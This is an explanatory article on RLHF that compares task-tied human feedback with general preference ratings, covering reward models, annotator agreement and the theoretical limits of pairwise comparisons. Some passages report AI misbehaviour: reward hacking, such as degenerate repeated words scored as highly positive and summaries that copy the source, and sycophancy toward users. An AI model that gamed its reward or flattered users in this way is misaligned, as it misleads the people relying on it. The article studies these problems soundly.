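# Task-tied human feedback and general preference ratings in training AI models

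## What separates task-tied feedback from a general preference rating?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one, as is usual with summaries, advice and conversation. The people who judge the outputs, called annotators (or "labelers" in many papers), are mostly contractors and crowdworkers. In a *general preference rating*, they judge which output is better, or how good one output is, with no criterion stated beyond overall quality. *Task-tied feedback* is either a judgement of an output against a stated purpose or criterion, or a measurement of what happened when someone used the output. Developers can use either kind in the same training procedure.

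### From judgements to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe on which most later work builds. They used it to make InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited. They began with a language model that had learned to predict text and trained it further to imitate example answers. Then came the feedback itself, in four steps:

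1. **Sample outputs.** The developer gives the model a prompt and draws several responses, between four and nine in this case.
2. **Collect judgements.** An annotator ranks the responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. **Fit a reward model.** A second network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, learns to output one number for any prompt and response, with higher numbers for the responses that annotators preferred.
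4. **Train against it.** The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step needs no annotators. Ouyang and colleagues fit the reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts, then trained on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

A reward model only approximates the annotators' judgement, so a language model can find outputs that score well but that no annotator would accept. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, removed this penalty in an experiment that used an automatic sentiment classifier in place of annotators. The model's continuations of a story turned into strings of words such as "instantly easily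 easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some later methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs, but they still learn from the same kind of judgement.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

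P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a difference of 3, about 95%. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice, which here is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices by lowering the average loss. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit equally well, since only the difference enters the formula.

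*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts how often one player beats another. The paper also allowed for mistakes by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never rises above 95%, however large the difference in scores.

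The reward model is trained on prompts, responses and annotators' choices. If an annotator picked response A because she imagined a reader in a hurry, the data doesn't mention that reader unless the question specified one and was stored with her answer.

### Four questions about one prompt

Take the prompt "My boiler has lost pressure. What should I do?" and two replies. Reply A explains why heating systems lose pressure, how to look for a leak and when to call an engineer. Reply B gives six short steps. A developer could collect any of the following kinds of feedback.

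| Form of feedback | What the annotator faces | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| General preference rating | "Which reply is better?" | A or B |
| Stated purpose | "A tenant with no technical knowledge is reading this on her phone beside the boiler. Which reply is better for her?" | A or B, with the description |
| Stated criterion | "Does the reply tell the reader to close the filling valve at the end?" | Yes or no for each reply |
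| Task outcome | No opinion to give: someone follows the reply at a boiler | Whether the pressure came back, minutes taken, errors made |

The three forms of task-tied feedback are the stated purpose, the stated criterion and the task outcome, and they can favor different replies even in this small example. An annotator might choose A for its thoroughness, switch to B once she hears about the tenant, and then notice that B leaves out the valve. The tenant might still get her heating back with B by guessing the missing step. With a stated purpose, the annotator still weighs everything about the reply, but for a particular reader. With a stated criterion, whoever chose the criterion has already done most of that weighing. A task outcome depends on who tried the task and on what the developer counts as finishing it.

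Feedback is not task-tied just because the prompt contains a request, since every prompt does. Ouyang and colleagues collected general preference ratings, even though they told their annotators to infer the intent of the user who had written the prompt and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the annotators were not the users, who might have meant something else.

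Some questions are hard to classify as task-tied or general. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers which of two replies was more helpful and honest or, in a separate exercise, which was more harmful. Both questions are best read as general ratings, because the researchers largely left crowdworkers to define "helpful" and "harmful" by their own intuitions, and "helpful" with no user or use specified is very close in meaning to "better". The harmfulness question is less certain, because "harmful" names a quality and so resembles a criterion.

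### Format and breadth are separate matters

The distinction between task-tied feedback and general preference ratings is separate from the one between comparing outputs and scoring them, though people often confuse the two. Annotators can compare or score outputs on either a stated criterion or overall quality. Ziegler and colleagues had annotators compare four continuations of a story and choose the "most positive and happy" one. Ouyang and colleagues collected 1–7 scores for overall quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used separate 1–7 scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence.

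Researchers prefer comparisons to scores for practical reasons that have little to do with the feedback's purpose. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and dropped them. Two good annotators would often use the scale differently, scores drifted as the model changed, and when many scores were 7 or 8, an annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Comparisons lose information too. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

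The distinction is also separate from whether the developer trains the model for one job or many, though people confuse the two. A model that only summarises can learn from an annotator told only to "pick the best summary", while annotators for a general assistant can be asked narrow questions. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators ranked the outputs overall and also answered yes/no questions about each one, such as whether it gave harmful advice or met a constraint in the instruction. The researchers used those answers to evaluate the models and trained the reward model on the rankings.

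### How the two approaches developed

In the early experiments, researchers told annotators what the task was. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds to choose between two clips. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready formula.

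Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019. On the two tasks with a single criterion, positive mood and vivid physical description, 5,000 comparisons were enough for annotators to prefer the trained model to the original in 88% and 86% of cases. Summarisation, where the instructions asked for the best summary, meaning one that was useful, accurate and intelligible on its own, went less well. After 60,000 labels the model mostly copied, and whole copied sentences made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that annotators had not judged the quality they were meant to judge, and suspected that some had looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Summaries are also harder to check than moods, so the experiment cannot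 show how much of the difference came from the question and how much from the task.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with a stated purpose for the summaries. They judged each one by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Annotators got regular feedback, a chat room for questions, and detailed instructions that listed essence, clarity, accuracy and other qualities in rough order of weight, with no fixed rule for trading one against another. People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from the stated purpose, because the researchers also changed the supervision of annotators, the size of the models and the timing of data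 collection.

The general assistants that arrived in 2022 had no single purpose to which feedback could be tied. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, 46% asked for some kind of writing, and the rest ranged from brainstorming to classification. Bai and colleagues argued for asking raters an open question, on the grounds that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. A list of criteria would have given up part of that advantage. They also hoped that varied data from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set. But intuition was sometimes a poor guide. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, even though they had been told that lying is not helpful.

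In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking annotators whether each output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. They pointed out that toxic text is harmful from a public chatbot but useful for training a filter against it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which specifies the use. DeepMind went further the same year with its dialogue model Sparrow, having annotators judge replies against one rule at a time.

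Little is publicly known about current practice. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert writes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they divide the work between human and AI judgements. Lambert describes a trade in human data that involves professional workforces, long instruction documents with priorities and corner cases, and weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. Such documents could easily contain purposes and criteria, so readers can't tell from the label "preference data" which kind of feedback a modern dataset holds. Lambert has built these pipelines at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, but he writes about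 the closed companies as an outsider.

Chat applications also collect feedback from their own users, who choose between two answers shown side by side or click a thumbs-up button. These users have a real purpose, but the click alone does not record it, so the result is still a general preference rating.

Human preferences are now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, combined such checks with general preference rewards. A correct answer resembles a task outcome, but this report doesn't count it as task-tied feedback because no person has used the answer to do anything. Developers have also begun to train models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an output. Lambert treats rubrics as a form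 of AI feedback.

### Agreement between annotators

Claims that one kind of feedback is cleaner than another usually rest on inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label to the same item. The published rates for general assistants and summaries are moderate. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% in a separate group that had not passed the screening test. Stiennon and colleagues report 72% among annotators on their training data. Their annotators agreed with the researchers about 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair of summaries and the annotator's skill. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers.

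Raw agreement percentages are misleading when the questions differ, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people flipping coins would agree on about half of all two-way choices. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the annotators' observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to items at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance. Alpha works with missing labels and any number of annotators, and on a numerical scale it can treat 6 versus 7 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 7.

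Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing general ratings with yes/no criteria. Suppose nine in ten replies pass some criterion. Annotators who answered "yes" and "no" at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 85% gives an alpha of only about 0.17. For a choice between two replies, with picks evenly split, a lower agreement of 73% gives a much higher alpha of about 0.46.

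The same arithmetic changes how the early results look. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 62% of choices, compared with 73% among researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study. But the 2019 choices were among four options, where chance gives 25%, and after correction the two figures are almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.46 if picks spread evenly. The 2019 data also give an early reason not to assume that a criterion produces agreement. According to the paper's appendix, hired annotators agreed with each other 38% of the time on the "most positive and happy" continuation and 46% of the time on the best summary. (The main text gives the same two figures for agreement between annotators and authors.) The texts differed as well as the questions, so this is only weak evidence against criteria, but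 it is certainly not evidence for them.

High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. When two of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers both prefer the reply with the dead web address, their choices count as agreement, and the reward model learns from them as it would from any others.

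## What does a general preference rating record?

An annotator who compares the two boiler replies and picks B adds one label to the dataset. Because only two labels were possible, hers carries at most one bit of information. It records which reply she preferred, but not why or by how much. She may have liked the short steps, or she may have thought the replies nearly equal and picked B because she had to pick one. A ranking of several replies records more preferences, but still not how strong they are.

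A comparison doesn't record how much better one response is than another, and developers need to know this when deciding which improvements to pursue. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine a choice between two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A adds 100 units and B only 0.4. Real training runs also involve such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model directly on comparisons and tracked 100 held-out examples, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss.

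The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to recover the strength of preferences from how often people make each choice. Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling choices over many similar pairs. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that frequency measures how consistently people prefer one reply to another, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everybody would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both pairs about the same difference in score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) raises a further doubt, that real choices may not fit any hidden quality score.

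### Inferring reasons from many choices

The reasons for preferences are easier to recover than their sizes, at least across a large dataset, which can show patterns that a single choice can't. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for these reasons in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. They kept 18,319 votes on single-turn English conversations and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list preferences that could explain each vote. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct labels. The researchers grouped similar labels and dropped categories that appeared in under 1% of the data. The remaining 21 categories cover, by their count, more than 89% of the preferences found.

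Clarity appears in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%, so a vote for the "better" response can reward either more detail or less. The mix of categories also depends on the topic. Humor matters in questions about the arts and humanities but hardly at all in those about computer science.

The 89% figure is the share of inferred preferences that fit one of the 21 categories, not the share of votes that the categories predict. The voters didn't give these reasons themselves. To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of answers with the winning vote and asked why somebody might have preferred the winner. More than 70% of the time, they chose the reason GPT-4o had generated, and only 8.35% of the time did they choose "other reason(s)". Other people therefore found the inferred reasons plausible, but the original voters could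 still have had different ones.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared responses without starting from guesses about individual votes. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature toward a single recognisable contrast, such as one response using emojis and the other not.

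The features are only numbers at this point, so each one needs a description. The researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature was strong and asked what distinguished the responses. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded any feature whose description did not match its values. They looked at the annotators' choices only in the last step, when they used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a two-way choice, to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning with the difference in length held constant.

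The method distinguishes a *measurable preference*, which is any feature on which the paired responses differ, from an *expressed preference*, which is a feature that also predicts the annotator's choice. If both replies in every pair are equally formal, the dataset cannot show whether people like formality, no matter how many annotators take part. What a dataset can measure therefore depends on how its responses were sampled, as two of the datasets show. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were drawn independently from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or recommend concrete steps.

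### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and focused on five. The table gives two features from each, with the percentage-point change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Who chose | Features and their effects |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The crowdworkers recruited by Bai and colleagues | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions, +7; going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
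| PRISM | Annotators encouraged to raise contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone, +9; declining to give an opinion on controversial topics, −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold type, +19; refusing the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Practical steps over advice about mindset, +17; emphasis on sustainability, −34 |
| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes on comments | Anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, +10; informal language, +7 |

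A few preferences, mainly for direct answers and structured formatting, hold across nearly all datasets, but most vary from one dataset to another. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF preferred replies that deflected harmful requests, while Chatbot Arena users penalised refusal more heavily than any other feature. A flippant joke makes a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets to train one model, and the standard method does not represent these disagreements, so opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably. The conflicts don't show that the groups of raters have different values, because the prompts, responses and settings also differed.

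Annotators within one dataset disagree as well. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns one score for everybody will reflect the majority's preferences.

The sustainability result shows how ratings can mislead when they don't record the annotators' reasons. The 34-point penalty probably reflects annotators rejecting an irrelevant digression rather than hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model learns only that responses mentioning the environment tend to lose, so it may go on penalising them when somebody asks about the environment.

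These effects are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that each feature caused the choices. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the prominence of tone and formatting in their results is not evidence that annotators ignore accuracy.

Researchers can correct a dataset once they know which preferences it records. Movva and colleagues found pairs on Chatbot Arena in which one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content. Voters had overwhelmingly chosen the response that complied. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. One trained after the correction scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas such as mathematics. Applying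 the same correction to the site's ranking moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points.

This is strong evidence that a small, identifiable part of the data caused most of the harm. But nothing in the votes themselves showed that they were wrong. The researchers made that judgement, in effect by applying a stated criterion (refuse toxic requests) to votes that people had cast without one.

### Do annotators reward agreement?

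Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them, led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Many researchers have blamed general preference ratings for this tendency. If people choose replies that agree with them, training on those choices will produce models that agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that this explanation needs a more precise test, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

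The researchers took up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. People had already chosen the responses they preferred. An AI judge then labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each response agreed with it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In the researchers' checks, the judge's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time.

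The main measure is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this conclusion, with a gap of 14.5 points when the user makes a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 2.3 points. Two of the paper's researchers also helped to build that dataset. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit, because its voters favoured agreement more when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal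 claim (a gap of 23.4 points) than when the user made a valid factual one (14.2).

The results are evidence against the idea that people everywhere reward flattery. But preference data could still teach a model to flatter, even if annotators mostly choose well. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user. A reward model trained on those choices may learn that agreement itself is good, and then also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

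### A limit on learning from any comparison

Better annotators and more data would fix some of these problems, but the comparisons still wouldn't record how much better one response is than another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even an unlimited supply of perfect comparisons can lead to a poor model.

They treat a language model as a fixed collection of strategies for answering, acquired when it first learned to predict text. Later training only changes which strategy the model applies to which query. A strategy's utility on a query is how good its answer would be, all things considered. Their smallest example has three queries and three strategies, and the model cannot distinguish the queries, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The numbers below are one instance of this example.

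| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C has the highest total and is the best single strategy. Now suppose an annotator who never makes mistakes compares the strategies two at a time. On each of the first two queries, A beats both rivals and C beats B. On the third, B beats both rivals and C beats A. A gets four wins, C three and B two. Standard RLHF in effect picks the option with the most wins (voting theorists call this the Borda count), so it trains the model to use A. C loses overall because it is a compromise that never comes first, and the comparisons do not record margins. A beats C narrowly on the first two queries, while C beats A by a wide margin on the third.

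No algorithm that uses only the comparisons can solve this problem, because different utilities can produce the same comparisons. Suppose C's utilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. C would still come second on every query, so the comparisons would not change, but its total would now be 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

The general theorem covers every pretrained model in this framework and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For any such pair there is some set of utilities on which

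utility of the best attainable model / utility of the trained model ≥ c × √m

where m is the number of strategies and c is a fixed constant. With 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case ratio is ten times as large. The theorem assumes that the comparisons are free of error, that the algorithm may ask for any comparison it wants, and that computing power is unlimited. It also assumes far more possible queries than strategies or internal categories for sorting them, so the model cannot learn the right strategy for each query separately. In the small example, a model that could recognise the third query would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3.

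This worst-case result shows that bad cases exist for any algorithm, but not that they are common. Nobody can count the strategies in a real language model, so the formula gives no figure for an actual system.

Annotators' mistakes can carry information about how much better one answer is than another. If people choose wrongly more often when two answers are close in value, and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the rate of disagreement reveals the size of the difference, and earlier theoretical work found that RLHF can succeed. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers mostly cannot verify how the error rate depends on the size of the difference. They also prove that a slightly different relation brings the problem back. Suppose the chance of picking an answer is its share of the pair's total utility. Answers worth 1 and 0.5 then produce a two-to-one split, but so do answers worth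 0.02 and 0.01, so the data cannot show which query deserves more attention. Under this rule, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to m itself.

Zhao and colleagues think the problem arises in practice for reasoning, where a model that often goes back to check its steps solves more problems overall but looks long-winded on any single easy one. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because the judge was an AI, the result only suggests what people would prefer.

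The proof does not depend on which question the annotator answers, so the limit applies to task-tied comparisons as much as to general ones. If she is told about the tenant beside the boiler, or asked which reply explains the filling valve better, she may choose a different reply, perhaps for better reasons. Her answer still records only which reply she judged better, not by how much. A measured outcome can avoid this limit if the developer keeps the measurement. If the tenant restores the boiler's pressure in four minutes with one reply and forty with the other, recording only that the first did better loses the size of the difference.

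Scores can avoid it too, if they mean the same thing across prompts. Relatively few may be enough: Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor by combining comparisons with scores, and the number of scores required grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. But an ordinary five-point rating may not qualify, since nothing guarantees that a 5 is worth five times as much as a 1.

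Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another and collected over 25,000 answers. The value was 6.34 on the researchers' scale for a pair that set a full answer about data structures against a stray spreadsheet error message. It was 0.13 for two adequate explanations of the nuclear family. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. This shows that the amounts follow a pattern that comparisons miss, although a model trained on amounts has an advantage at predicting them, and the payments were hypothetical. The annotators worked without a stated purpose, so a general rating can record how strong a preference is, while a task-tied comparison can fail to record it.

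### What comparisons do well

Comparisons still have an advantage for qualities that people recognise but cannot define. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different AI models, and asks which is better. Most readers can answer at once, though few could write a scoring rule for poems or a better poem themselves.

Comparisons are also cheap to collect, but the saving is limited. The annotators who named sums of money reported that doing so added only about 6–10% to the time per item. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter divided a fixed annotation budget between example answers and comparisons, and found that training on examples alone worked best below about 1,000 annotated items.

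A stronger argument is that general ratings can record qualities nobody thought to specify. A developer would be unlikely to think of a rule against recommending out-of-the-way places, yet Movva and colleagues found a 7-point preference against such recommendations among Community Alignment annotators. The named features also miss some of what predicts annotators' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. Some of the difference may come from qualities that would be easy to name once noticed, since the researchers allowed only 32 features per dataset.

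## What is lost when annotators must guess the purpose?

The question "What does a stent do?" could come from a patient who is about to have one put into an artery or from a medical student revising for an exam. Unless the annotator is told the purpose, she has to guess who is asking before she can choose between a plain answer and a technical one.

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in every conceivable circumstance. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many, perhaps most, of the choices annotators face call for non-basic judgements, which extra information could reverse. For example, the better answer may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, if the question is medical, or on where the reader lives, if it is about etiquette. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024)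 reports that benchmarks for comparing language models are full of such underspecified queries.

Pitis and colleagues describe the situation with an intent-utility model. A user has an intent i, and every answer y has a utility u(i, y) for that intent. She writes a prompt, which reveals only part of the intent. The annotator reads the prompt, infers an intent and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula:

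P(A preferred to B, given intent i) = σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B))

where σ is the logistic function. Utility depends on the intent, so an answer has no single value for a prompt. It has only an average value over the intents that could lie behind the prompt, weighted by how likely each one is. The researchers take this average as what an ideal annotator would judge by.

### Patients and students

Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about stents are patients and 30% are medical students, with the utilities below. The numbers are invented.

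| Who is asking | Plain answer | Technical answer | Gap (plain − technical) | Annotators who pick the plain answer | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73.1% | 61% |
| Medical student | 0 | 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 96% |
| Not stated | 0.7 on average | 1.2 on average | −0.5 on average | 51.7% | 50% |

Suppose annotators aren't told who is asking, and 70% imagine someone better served by the plain answer while 30% imagine someone better served by the technical one. The plain answer then wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the plain answer higher by log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07, although the technical answer is better by 0.5 on average.

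The error comes from pooling choices that annotators made for different imaginary people. If each annotator weighed patients and students together, they would face a gap of −0.5 and pick the plain answer 38% of the time, and the reward model would recover the right average. More careful annotators would make the pooled result worse. If they never made mistakes, everyone who imagined a patient would pick the plain answer, which would win 70% of the time, and the fitted gap would grow to +0.85.

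Once the developer states who is asking and stores that with each label, the reward model can recover both gaps, +1 and −4. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of picking the plain answer, so expected agreement also rises, from about 50% to 0.7 × 61% + 0.3 × 96%, or about 71%, even though the annotators are no more skilled or attentive than before. Much of the disagreement that had looked like random clicking came from annotators answering two different questions.

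The example assumes that Bradley-Terry gaps measure real benefit, although Whitfill and Slocum object that they measure only how consistently people choose.

### Two sources of error

The same model lets Pitis and colleagues separate two mistakes that a reward model can make. Let z stand for the context (here, who is asking), p(z) for its probability and Δ_z for the true utility gap between two answers in that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. The true gap is Σ p(z)Δ_z, and the estimated gap is Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂_z, gives

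error = Σ p(z)[Δ_z − Δ̂_z] + Σ Δ̂_z[p(z) − p̂(z)]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first term measures the model's error in judging the answers when the asker is specified. The second measures its error in estimating who is asking, with more weight on contexts where the choice of answer matters more. For example, a model might have both stent gaps right but estimate that 90% of askers are patients. Its first term is 0 and its second is 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1. It estimates a gap of 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 when the true gap is −0.5, so its error is also 1 and the bound is exact here.

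If a model judges well when given the context, the remaining problem is to identify the context. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest that developers spend part of their annotation budget on describing contexts instead of ranking more answers. The bound doesn't prove that this would work better, because it only sets an upper limit on the error, and an ordinary reward model, which never estimates p̂, might do as well.

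The bound also doesn't determine how detailed a context should be. With no context, the second term vanishes and all the difficulty is in the first. With a context such as "the preferred response is the plain one", the first term vanishes, but inferring the context is as hard as writing the answer. The researchers conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

### How a reward model combines conflicting choices

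Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the asker an annotator imagines, the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the question she was answering and her random slips.

They prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a response beats another one picked at random. The proof is short. Training stops when no small change to the scores lowers the loss, and at that point every response a satisfies

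Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c)

where c runs over the other responses. In words, the number of wins that the scores predict for a response equals the number it actually gets. Suppose a wins more often than b but has a score no higher than b's. Because σ is an increasing function, the scores would then predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the equation. So the response with more wins must have the higher score. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the argument.) The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

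Zhao and colleagues use the same voting rule to show what happens when a model can't tell queries apart. Here the votes come from people, or from one person's guesses about different users. With only two responses, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. With three, it can differ from both the majority's choice and the response with the highest average utility, as in this counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

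| Response | Utility for 60% of annotators | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Average share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, and A has more than twice B's average utility. The reward model still scores B highest, because B beats C 90% of the time.

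Whether one response ranks first can depend on whether another is in the dataset, even if nobody would ever want that other response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point by defining the Borda score against responses drawn from whatever distribution the developer sampled. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five prefer blue. Without green, blue beats red by three to two.

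Annotators can exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. The three who like blue could falsely rank red last, which would cut red's wins to four and put blue first with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is well known to create this incentive, and preference learning inherits it. The paper has no evidence that annotators have ever acted on it.

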